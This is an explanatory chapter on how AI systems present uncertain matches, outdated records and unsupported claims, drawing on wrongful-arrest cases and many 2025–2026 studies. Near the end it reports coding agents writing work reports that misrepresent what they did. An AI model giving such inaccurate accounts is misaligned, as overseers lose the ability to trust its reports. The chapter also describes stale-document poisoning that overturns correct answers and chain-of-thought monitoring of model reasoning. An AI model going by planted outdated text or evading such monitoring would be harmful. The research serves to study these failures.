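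Lam and colleagues set tighter margins in the higher bands, where a false link does more damage because the system is likely to accept it automatically. Reviewing about 7% of pairs instead of about 23% roughly doubled the error in the estimated overall match rate. Accuracy fell most in the middle bands, where true and false pairs are mixed, and estimates for the highest bands remained accurate.

The best sample depends on its purpose. Reviewers deciding individual cases should concentrate on the middle band, but measuring how often the system is wrong also requires pairs from both ends. A sample with a disproportionate share of ambiguous pairs will make the system look worse than it is unless the analyst weights each group by its real size. Random checks of accepted cases take time that reviewers could spend on doubtful ones, but without these checks the company can't know how many errors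 resemble the 46.

### Arrests after a face match

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and left when the teller refused. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), Detective Ryan Kilmer then ran a picture from the bank's security camera through face-recognition software. It returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of another man. Osorio's later lawsuit does not explain why the detective settled on him.

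Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report. At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which can protect officials from being sued.

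The ruling doesn't decide whether Kilmer is liable, and he denies wrongdoing, but it bears on what an explanation should contain. Meredith saw good reason to think the court would not have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. That picture would presumably have included a second candidate.

A Florida case includes a facial recognition match score. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, is suing over his arrest in August 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he was later cleared. The details below come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Dillon. They are allegations that no court has tested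 yet.

A sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search and emailed the result to the investigating officer, whose notes describe "a 93% match on facial features." The sergeant allegedly did not tell the officer how many candidates the search had returned, what the others scored, or that the result was only a lead. The picture was probably a photograph of a computer screen, with the suspect's face turned and partly in shadow.

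As the complaint points out, 93% was not the probability that the suspect was Dillon. To estimate that, the officer would have needed to know how often pictures of different people score that high at that image quality, how many faces the software had compared, and how likely the suspect was to be among them. The complaint does not identify the database, but it says that Florida's FACES system, which the sheriff's office could access, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At the false match rate in the invented search above, searching that many images would produce about 385 false candidates.

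The officer then had a colleague show six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant manager, who was "100%" sure that Dillon was the man. This was not independent confirmation, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect, while police choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the candidate. Fellegi and Sunter's weights show how little such an identification adds. Suppose that a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time. Her choice adds a weight of log2(0.8/0.167), or about 2.3, if she would pick an innocent person only one time in six, but only about 0.2 if she would pick a close lookalike 70% of the time.

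Other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the three days around the incident. Dillon had also told the officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the warrant application included the 93% but left out all of this evidence.

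The complaint lists other Florida cases. In 2015 the FACES software reported low confidence in a match to Willie Allen Lynch, but an analyst still told Jacksonville officers that he was the likely drug seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false. Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Police in Orlando wrongfully arrested Beau Burgess in August 2025. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) adds the case of a 38-year-old Jacksonville man, identified as "Nick", whose arrest cost him $45,000.

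The complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, more than half of which involved a photo line-up. Kimberlee Williams's detention was one of the longest. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, she spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. These cases show how a false match can lead to an arrest, but not how often it does, because nobody has a count of all the searches or of the errors that never became public.

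### Reporting a match

Both police departments already had a written rule that a face match was only an investigative lead. That was evidently not enough. The Jacksonville Beach rule, according to the complaint, did not specify what officers had to check before seeking a warrant. A label such as "lead only" is more useful if the explanation also gives the reader the means to test the match. (How people behave once a case reaches them is a subject for "Sending a case to a person".)

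When an AI system reports a low-confidence match, it should list which fields agreed, which disagreed and which were missing. It should describe the runner-up, because the top candidate is much less certain when another is close behind. It should also give the size of the collection, which readers need to interpret the score, and mention any weakness in the input, such as a blurred picture. It should present the result as a lead and name a check that could prove it wrong.

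For the invoice, a weak version would be:

> Supplier identified: Tarnbrook Fixing Ltd (96% match).

A reader could easily take the 96% for a probability. A better version would be:

> This invoice may come from Tarnbrook Fixing Ltd, an approved supplier, but I have not confirmed that, so this is only a lead. The names differ by one letter and the town is the same, but the phone numbers are different and the invoice gives no company registration number. I compared the invoice with all 6,000 suppliers on the approved list, and the next closest was Tarnbrook Fasteners Ltd, in another town. The sender's registration number would show whether it is the same company.

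As with a failed search, ordinary software can produce most of this text. Similarly, the Mastercard system's models had to report separately on whether the street, postcode, city, state and country matched, and the software rejected any choice where one of them did not. The better version gives no percentage because nobody has measured how often matches like this one are right. If the company had checked a few hundred past matches, the assistant could report the share that were right instead of a similarity score.

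## Stale records

Suppose the company has established that the invoice really does come from the approved supplier, Tarnbrook Fixing Ltd. The bank details in the supplier's record may still be out of date, and nothing in the record would show it. To judge whether the details still hold, a reader needs to keep four dates apart:

- **When somebody wrote the record.** A clerk entered these details on 13 March 2023.
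- **When somebody last checked it.** A colleague confirmed them with the supplier on 6 October 2025.
- **The period in which it applies.** This began when the supplier started using the account and ends when it stops, which may already have happened.
- **The date the question is about.** The company wants to pay on 4 December 2026.

Software often displays a "last modified" date for a record, which doesn't show when each detail was last checked. If a clerk corrected a supplier's phone number last week, the whole record may carry last week's date even though nobody looked at the bank details.

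Always choosing the newest record would also be a mistake, because some questions are about the past. An auditor who asks where a payment went in 2024 needs the details that applied in 2024. Similarly, an old customs rate is still the right answer for goods imported while it was in force. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. The best model averaged 68.5%, even with the relevant documents in its prompt. In 116 of the questions, the prompt also contained a confident statement of the wrong version, and no model scored above 27.6% on those.

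### The model's training cutoff

A language model adds a fifth date, its training cutoff, when its training text ends. Developers usually publish this date, but it is only a rough guide to what the model knows. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a cutoff by finding the date at which a model's answers to dated questions get worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, that date was September 2023, but OpenAI had declared July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. A system should therefore take the cutoff from the developer's documentation or a test, never from the model's own answer.

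Even a measured cutoff is a simplification. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, a decline and a low level, which allows for knowledge that fades over several months. A model can also be up to date on one subject and behind on another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models on 18 recurring facts and found that some answers were current, while others had once been correct but were out of date. The release date is a firmer limit, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), because most developers stop changing a model's internal numbers at release, but later updates to its standing instructions can add newer information.

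A model may also have learned about a change and still answer as if it had not happened. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. But when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those models gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. When the question included a date after the reform, this rose to as much as 100%.

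For most models, the date also worked better in the question than in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. With today's date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province. These were small follow-up tests on 80 addresses, but the fix is easy because a program can add the date to every question.

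### When an old document overturns a correct answer

Retrieval is the usual way around a training cutoff, but a retrieved document may be older than what the model already knows. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) takes its title from cases where an outdated document makes a model wrong on a question that it answers correctly without one. This can happen without forgery, because the document was correct when it was written.

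The researchers collected 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine in 2024 that had told judges to defer to federal agencies. Each reversal came with a question, the current answer, the superseded answer, and a short dated text supporting each. The measure was

poisoning rate = correct answers that become wrong after the outdated text / all answers correct without any text

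The rate on the medical questions was 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B when the heading gave only the document's year and the models were not told to follow the document. In the other three domains it ranged from 15% to 44%. The medical rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Those higher rates partly reflect obedience to the instruction, but a developer who wants answers to come from the company's files could easily write a similar one.

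Larger models were no safer under the same instruction, with Llama-3.1-70B losing 91% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-72B losing 85%. GPT-5.5, a frontier model from April 2026, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, probably under that instruction too. It abandoned a smaller share in other fields, with 12 of 46 answers lost in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

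The models followed current documents just as readily. When six open-weight models received the up-to-date medical text, none of their correct answers became wrong, and they corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. They seem to have followed whatever document they were given, which helps only if the search finds the right version.

Asking a model whether a document is outdated did not solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the outdated text, it failed to give the current answer to 35 of 53 questions.

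### A date is not an end of validity

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can use dates to decide if a document still applies. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice ended. Each model read the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date before that point and once with a date after it. The question, the answer options and the instructions stayed the same, so a perfect model would switch from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. The score was

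gap = share of old answers while the document applies − share of old answers after it stops applying

A gap of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the date made no difference overall. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
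| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5-72B made the switch in 6 of the 50 cases when it was given only dates, and in all 50 when it was also told when the advice ended.

Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a failure to work out from dates whether evidence still applies. That is a little harsh, because the dates alone don't contain the answer. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force when a question is asked in 2025, and a model can know that it was reversed only if it learned about the reversal in training. The practical lesson for system designers is to store the date a document stops being valid alongside the document, whenever somebody knows that date.

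Preferring newer documents is a weaker substitute. One tested ranking rule gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a small bonus for text that mentions replacing something else. When the dates were accurate, it lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but more than half of the correct answers still became wrong. When the dates were wrong, the rule never selected the current document.

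### What happens when the register is incomplete

Organisations often keep a register of which document replaced which, and when. The register can show when a document stopped being valid, but only if somebody entered its replacement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested how an incomplete register affects AI judges, which are models that check another system's answers before a user sees them.

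The researchers used Requests for Comments, the numbered documents that define many internet standards. From the publisher's index, they took 48 cases in which a newer document had replaced an older one. For each case, a judge received a question about which document specified something on a given date, and an answer that wrongly cited the older document. It also received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that announced the replacement. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason for objecting.

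With a correct line from the register, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about as many as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so the register wrongly showed 24 of the older documents as "in force". They also tried three other ways of presenting the same faulty register.

To measure false alarms, they added 48 correct answers citing an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The table gives the number of errors caught out of the 24 that the register missed, with false alarms out of 48 in brackets.

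| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | Warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

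Every judge did worse with the faulty register than with no register, and a second random choice of deletions gave the same result. The judges had the evidence both times. In nearly all missed cases they approved the answer without comment, so a user would have had no hint of a conflict.

With the warning and the "unverified" label, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, although Claude had lost too few for its recovery to be statistically clear. Their false alarms also rose again, to roughly the level without a register, so these judges seem to have switched from relying on the register to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. Gemma mostly kept following the register whatever the label.

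Shah and colleagues also gave the judges an explicit option to report that the register and the texts disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 errors, and no other judge used it more than three times. An option like this is worth including in a report form, but a developer can't assume a model will use it.

The results from the texts alone may overstate how often stale records would be caught elsewhere. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new titles were nearly identical, which makes a replacement easy to guess. A contract amendment, by contrast, can look nothing like the contract it changes.

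### Why "no replacement recorded" is not "in force"

For all 24 documents whose entries the researchers had deleted, "no replacement recorded" was true but "in force" was false, because the first phrase describes the register and the second describes the document. The chance that a document with no recorded replacement is still in force can be calculated in the same way as for a failed search (see "Missing sources"), with a replacement in place of the purchase order. In the experiment, 48 of the 96 older documents had a replacement and the register contained half of those replacements, so one in three of the older documents without a recorded replacement was out of date. If the register had contained 99% of the replacements, the share would have been about one in a hundred. Software that displays "in force" when the field is empty relies on the register being almost complete, and usually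 no one has measured how complete it is.

The true wording didn't help the judges much either, as the table shows. An explanation that uses that wording should also state how complete the register is.

### Memory that retires old facts

AI agents have the same problem with the notes they keep between sessions. A new note about a user's address doesn't remove the old one, and a search may return both. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. When the statements included the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

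All the new errors repeated the obsolete fact. However, models may accept real updates more easily, because these "new" facts were invented and the old ones often matched what the models had learned in training. One update, for example, credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais.

Users often don't say outright that a fact about them has changed. A user may say that they cycle to work and mention months later that they have broken a leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such cases, and the best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. For changes to a single fact, such as where the user lives, the model recognised 92% of the outdated facts when asked about them directly. It rejected only 30% when the question assumed the old fact was still true, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the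 user rides a bike every day".

One solution is to determine which facts are still current when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a system that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system adds a new entry and marks the old one as ended. It keeps the old entry with its start and end dates but leaves it out of searches for current facts. The system's record is called bi-temporal because it stores when a fact applied separately from when the system received it.

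This system answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly across four sets of 20 to 30 simple software facts that had changed, compared with 20% to 43% for ordinary retrieval. Yadav sells the system. The test sentences followed fixed templates, and on messier text the step that extracts facts worked only about 44% of the time.

#### When an old fact returns

A rule that trusts the most recently read statement fails when an old one reappears. Suppose a system learns that the port is 8000, then that it is 8080, and later opens an old manual that lists 8000. The system treats the manual as newer information and restores the wrong port. In *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), showing the system 130 old statements again cut its accuracy from 98.5% to 10.8%.

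A guard that never restored a retired value brought accuracy back to 97.7%. But the guard would keep the wrong value if the old one became true again, for example because an engineer had undone the change. The system receives the same sequence, 8000, 8080, 8000, whether the last value is stale or correct, so no rule based only on the values and their order can be right in both cases. Yadav concludes that the system needs separate evidence of a change, such as an entry in the project's change log. Without it, the system should report the value as "unresolved". Chao and colleagues' prototype similarly marks a fact "unknown-current" when the old value is unsafe to use and nobody has supplied a new one.

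*PACMI* (2026) points out that retired facts may remain valid as historical records. An auditor asking about 2024, for example, needs them. But they should stay out of answers about the present. When Yadav's prompts included old values as well as current ones, accuracy on questions about the current value fell from 95.4% to 84.6%.

#### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A system can also have a low rate of outdated answers because it rarely answers. In Yadav's first study, ordinary retrieval gave the old value for only 1 of 20 changed configuration settings, but it attempted just 6 of the 20 questions. When the prompt required an answer, it gave the old value for 7. In the second study, a method that simply put the newest statements first gave outdated values for 0.8% of 130 questions, but it attempted only 72 and got about half of the 130 right. Anyone comparing such systems needs to know how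 many questions each one attempted and how many it got right, as well as its error rate.

### Dating an answer

When an AI system relies on a record, it should begin its explanation with an "as of" date so the reader knows what moment the answer is about. It should state when somebody last verified the record, and not substitute the date of writing or of the latest edit. As with a missing source, it should also say whether and where it looked for a replacement.

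The reader also needs to know how fast this kind of fact changes. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small model to sort questions into "evergreen" ones, whose answers stay the same, and "mutable" ones, whose answers change. That is enough to decide whether a date is needed at all, but bank details and share prices are both mutable and change at very different speeds. A rate is more informative. If a fraction *a* of such records changes each year, at a steady pace, then *t* years after the last check

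P(still correct) = (1 − a)^t

If 6% of suppliers change their bank account each year (the figures here are invented), bank details checked 14 months ago have a 93% chance of still being right. If half of all price lists change each year, a price checked 14 months ago has only a 45% chance. The company can estimate these rates from past changes in its own records.

"Bank details verified" would be true of Tarnbrook's record, since somebody did verify it in 2025, but a reader would take it to mean that the details are right today. The assistant could write this instead:

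> As of 4 December 2026, I can't confirm that these bank details are still correct. Staff last checked them with Tarnbrook Fixing Ltd on 6 October 2025. I found no later change in the supplier list or the shared finance folder, but suppliers usually announce changes by email, and I can't search staff mailboxes. About 6% of our suppliers change their bank account each year.

A fresh confirmation from the supplier would settle the matter (see "Asking for more data and narrowing the claim"). If an answer comes from the model's training and not from a record, it has no date of last verification. The explanation should then say that the model did not consult a document, give its training cutoff, and note that its knowledge of the final months before the cutoff may be patchy.

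## Unsupported inferences

An assistant can have every relevant document, all up to date and about the right company, and still draw a conclusion that the documents don't justify. This kind of unsupported inference is easy to confuse with an explanation that misreports how the system reached its answer, and a single answer can have both faults.

Suppose the accounts department asks whether 20% is the right rate of VAT on the Tarnbrook invoice. The assistant replies that the standard UK rate is 20% and cites Tarnbrook's supply contract. The answer is correct, but the contract provides only for VAT "at the rate in force". The assistant recalled the figure from its training text and cited a document on the same subject. The inference is unsupported because nobody could infer 20% from the contract. The citation also wrongly implies that the assistant read the figure there.

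An assistant can give a false account of how it reached an answer without making an unsupported inference, and it can also do the reverse. If it recalled the rate, attached a government page that gives it and claimed to have looked it up, the answer would be well supported but the account of the process would be false. If it concluded from the invoice that the goods had arrived, and openly described that reasoning, the account would be true but the inference would still be unsupported. Comparing an answer with its sources can reveal an unsupported inference, but detecting a false account of the process requires a record of what the system did.

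Zhao and colleagues count an answer as flawed if it lacks quoted evidence, even if it is correct. If asked about a rate that a contract doesn't specify, a model trained with their method should reply that the contract gives no figure, but that the rate is 20% according to general knowledge.

### Checking one claim at a time

The usual check splits a text into single claims, links each to a source passage, and tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. The checker can then label each claim. A *quoted* claim appears in the passage, and a *derived* claim follows from one or more passages by logic or arithmetic. An *assumed* claim is a premise the text relies on without evidence. An *unsupported* claim is one the text presents as a finding although no passage entails it.

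Suppose the assistant writes:

> Tarnbrook delivered 400 brackets on 24 November. The invoice is for £2,640 including VAT, which is £240 more than the agreed price, because steel has become more expensive.

| Claim | Closest passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is for £2,640 including VAT | Invoice: "Total inc. VAT £2,640" | Quoted |
| This is £240 more than the list price of 400 brackets | Invoice: 400 brackets, VAT at 20%. 2025 price list: £5.00 each before VAT | Derived (400 × £5.00 × 1.2 = £2,400) |
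| The 2025 list price is the agreed price for this order | None | Assumed |
| Tarnbrook delivered the brackets on 24 November | Invoice: "Dispatched 24 November" | Unsupported |
| Dearer steel caused the difference | None | Unsupported |

The assistant never states the assumption about the price list, so the checker finds it only by trying to derive "more than the agreed price" and noticing that a step is missing. The checker could easily pass the claim about delivery by mistake, because the closest passage has the right goods and the right date but is about dispatch rather than delivery.

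*CompareDR* (2026), a test of long research reports, instructs its checking model to judge the citation separately from the fact. If a report cites an invoice to show that goods were delivered, a delivery note found elsewhere would support the fact, but the citation to the invoice would still be wrong. The model also must not fill in missing premises itself, and it must count a source that supports only one part of a claim as partial support.

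Splitting a claim into parts can also cause errors, because a fragment such as "on 24 November" may match a passage about something else. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models check the who, what, when, where, why and how of each claim separately. The accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, fell from 88.7% to 61.1% on FEVER, a standard set of fact-checking claims. When the models compared the extracted evidence with the whole claim again, they recovered about half of the lost accuracy in the ten comparisons where splitting had reduced it.

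### How often citations support their claims

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 language models 222 medical questions that four clinical guidelines could answer. Each model received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation was genuine, and another model judged whether it supported every detail of its claim. The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

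| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support somewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

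Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1% mostly because it added details that its quotations didn't cover. In one answer it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation covered the aspirin and the dose, not the week, so a doctor who checked only the quotation couldn't confirm when to start. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the sections the model had read, so the score doesn't mean that it invented the rest. Longer sentences explain some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4, but Claude scored lower at every sentence length.

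Citations to the open web are harder to check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a real calculus textbook. The link works and the book is on the right subject, but the claim is false. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations of 14 models on 130 research questions. For the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

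The share of supported claims fell when models were allowed to search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

These rates are probably somewhat harsh. The judge counted uncertain claims as unsupported, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some it may not have been intended to cover. Another method gave much higher figures, so a support rate means little unless readers know how it was calculated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The paper also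 found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Tests of support can miss these if they leave out pages that don't load.

AI systems make partly supported claims much more often than false ones. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 77,272 claims in memos by four AI agents. Depending on the agent, the check fully verified 37% to 47% of claims, partly verified 27% to 42%, and refuted only 1% to 2%. People make such errors too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a manual estimate that about a quarter of citations in scientific papers misrepresent the source, and 11.9% do so seriously.

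### Where the errors enter

Many research systems divide the work among several AI agents. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. The comparison shows whether an agent added something or passed on an earlier mistake.

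Their method distinguishes invented sentences, which have no basis in the agent's input, from three other errors. A sentence may rely on input that had no citation, have a proper basis but no citation, or cite only some of the sources it needs. On a sample of 50 sentences, the method's results matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, agents that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of those were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and giving it original snippets instead of another agent's notes, raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%.

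Unsupported numbers are often real values reported for the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 numbers without support. Of these, 47 were real values from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A checker that only searches the files for each number would pass all 47, so checkers also have to test what each number measures.

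### How often checkers pass unsupported claims

Most of these measurements use a language model as the checker, and checkers make the same kinds of mistake as the models they check. Dey and Collomosse asked three small models whether evidence supported a claim and which text showed it. Across four datasets, when a model answered "supports", the text it cited entailed the claim only 30% to 69% of the time. Some verdicts were correct even though the cited text didn't entail the claim, so accuracy scores hid the problem. Llama3.1-8B was right on 67.4% of the claims in one dataset, but only 29.7% of its "supports" verdicts cited text that entailed the claim.

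*When Verification Fails* (2026) traces many false acceptances to claims with several conditions. Models of different families and sizes tended to accept such a claim when the evidence supported its most prominent part.

Checkers also struggle with details that a source never mentions. In one part of *JuryProbe* (2026), judges who had the reference text accepted 42 of 300 claims to which researchers had added false content absent from the reference. They accepted all 300 unaltered claims. An earlier version of the analysis gave a false acceptance rate of zero because a simulation had filled in the right answers for the judges.

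*GANDR* (2026) compared an automatic checker of legal answers with two law-trained annotators on 148 claims. About 80% of the claims the checker flagged deserved attention, and it flagged 87.5% of all the claims that did. These rates are less reassuring than they seem because the sample contained equal numbers of the checker's four verdicts, three of which were kinds of flag. The rates also imply that the annotators questioned roughly a third of the claims the checker had passed. In addition, the checker could not flag any claim it dropped when splitting the text.

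Two checkers can disagree widely about the same text. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, one checker found 28.8% of 2,000 claims unsupported and another found 11.0%, while 8.7% failed both checks. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote among several models would not settle which is right, because each model applies a different threshold and none of the thresholds comes from human judgement. The eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* scored about equally well on factual support, but a panel of six models had supplied the reference answers. A company should test such a checker on a few hundred claims that people have labelled before relying on it.

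Even an imperfect check can remove many errors. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how well six current systems, including OpenAI's Astra, could judge whether earlier papers had already answered a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

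What the checker sends back can affect whether a model corrects an unsupported claim. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made 33 unsupported final claims in 512 trials. It corrected all 33 when it received evidence that ruled them out, and none when the reply contained no information. So if the checker finds no passage that supports or contradicts a claim, the software should flag the claim rather than rely on the model to correct it ("Asking for more data and narrowing the claim" covers dropping or weakening such claims).

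### Missing premises

Some conclusions would follow from the evidence if one more statement were true. The invoice shows that Tarnbrook dispatched the brackets on 24 November. To conclude that they had arrived by 4 December, the assistant needs a premise such as "Tarnbrook's deliveries arrive within ten days".

Lin (2025), in *Abductive Inference in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a method for finding and testing such premises. If *E* is the evidence and *A* the answer, the task is to find a premise *P* such that

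E and P together entail A

The system first estimates whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, a language model suggests assumptions that would complete the reasoning. The system then checks that each assumption is consistent with the evidence, searches for outside support, and answers using the highest-scoring one.

The outside search is essential because there is always some premise that would support a given conclusion. For example, "Every invoice Tarnbrook sends is for goods that have arrived" would supply the missing premise here, and nothing in the files contradicts it.

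Lin reports a score of 75.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.8 for ordinary retrieval. This result calls for caution because the paper's list of test datasets doesn't match the datasets in its results. Its introductory example also treats "Socrates is mortal" as the missing premise, although it is the conclusion that follows from the other two statements. The scoring formula has a similar flaw, since it rewards premises that the evidence already entails, and these can't fill a gap. The sequence of steps is still useful if premises are scored mainly on independent support.

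The evidence a premise needs depends on how general the premise is. Past deliveries could show that 97% of Tarnbrook's shipments arrive within ten days. That would make it likely that this shipment arrived in that time, but it would not show that it did.

Disclosing a premise is enough when someone who can judge it will read the explanation before anyone acts on the conclusion. A purchasing manager who sees "assuming the 2025 price list still applies" may know that it doesn't. Disclosure is also enough if the conclusion would be the same whether or not the premise is true. But the system or a person must verify a premise that decides the outcome if the conclusion goes directly to a payment program, if the reader can't check the premise, or if a mistake would harm someone who can't object in time.

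A loan applicant is often in that position. arc42, a project that publishes templates for software architects, gives an example requirement for a lending system in which every factor in the explanation must trace to data recorded when the system made the decision. If any factor doesn't, the system may not issue a final decision and must send the application for manual review. ("How the level of risk sets the response" deals with how much checking a given risk justifies.)

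### Whether stated reasoning reflects the real process

An AI agent's account of its own work is often inaccurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote about finished tasks and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that misrepresented the work. The code still exists, so a checker can compare the report with it. The best detector identified such claims with an F1 score of 88.9%, compared with 67.9% for a simpler method.

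A model's reasoning can't be compared with a finished product, but many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI's page *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading these steps can reveal misbehaviour far better than looking at actions and answers alone. But the paper behind that page, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that changes in training could make the steps less revealing.

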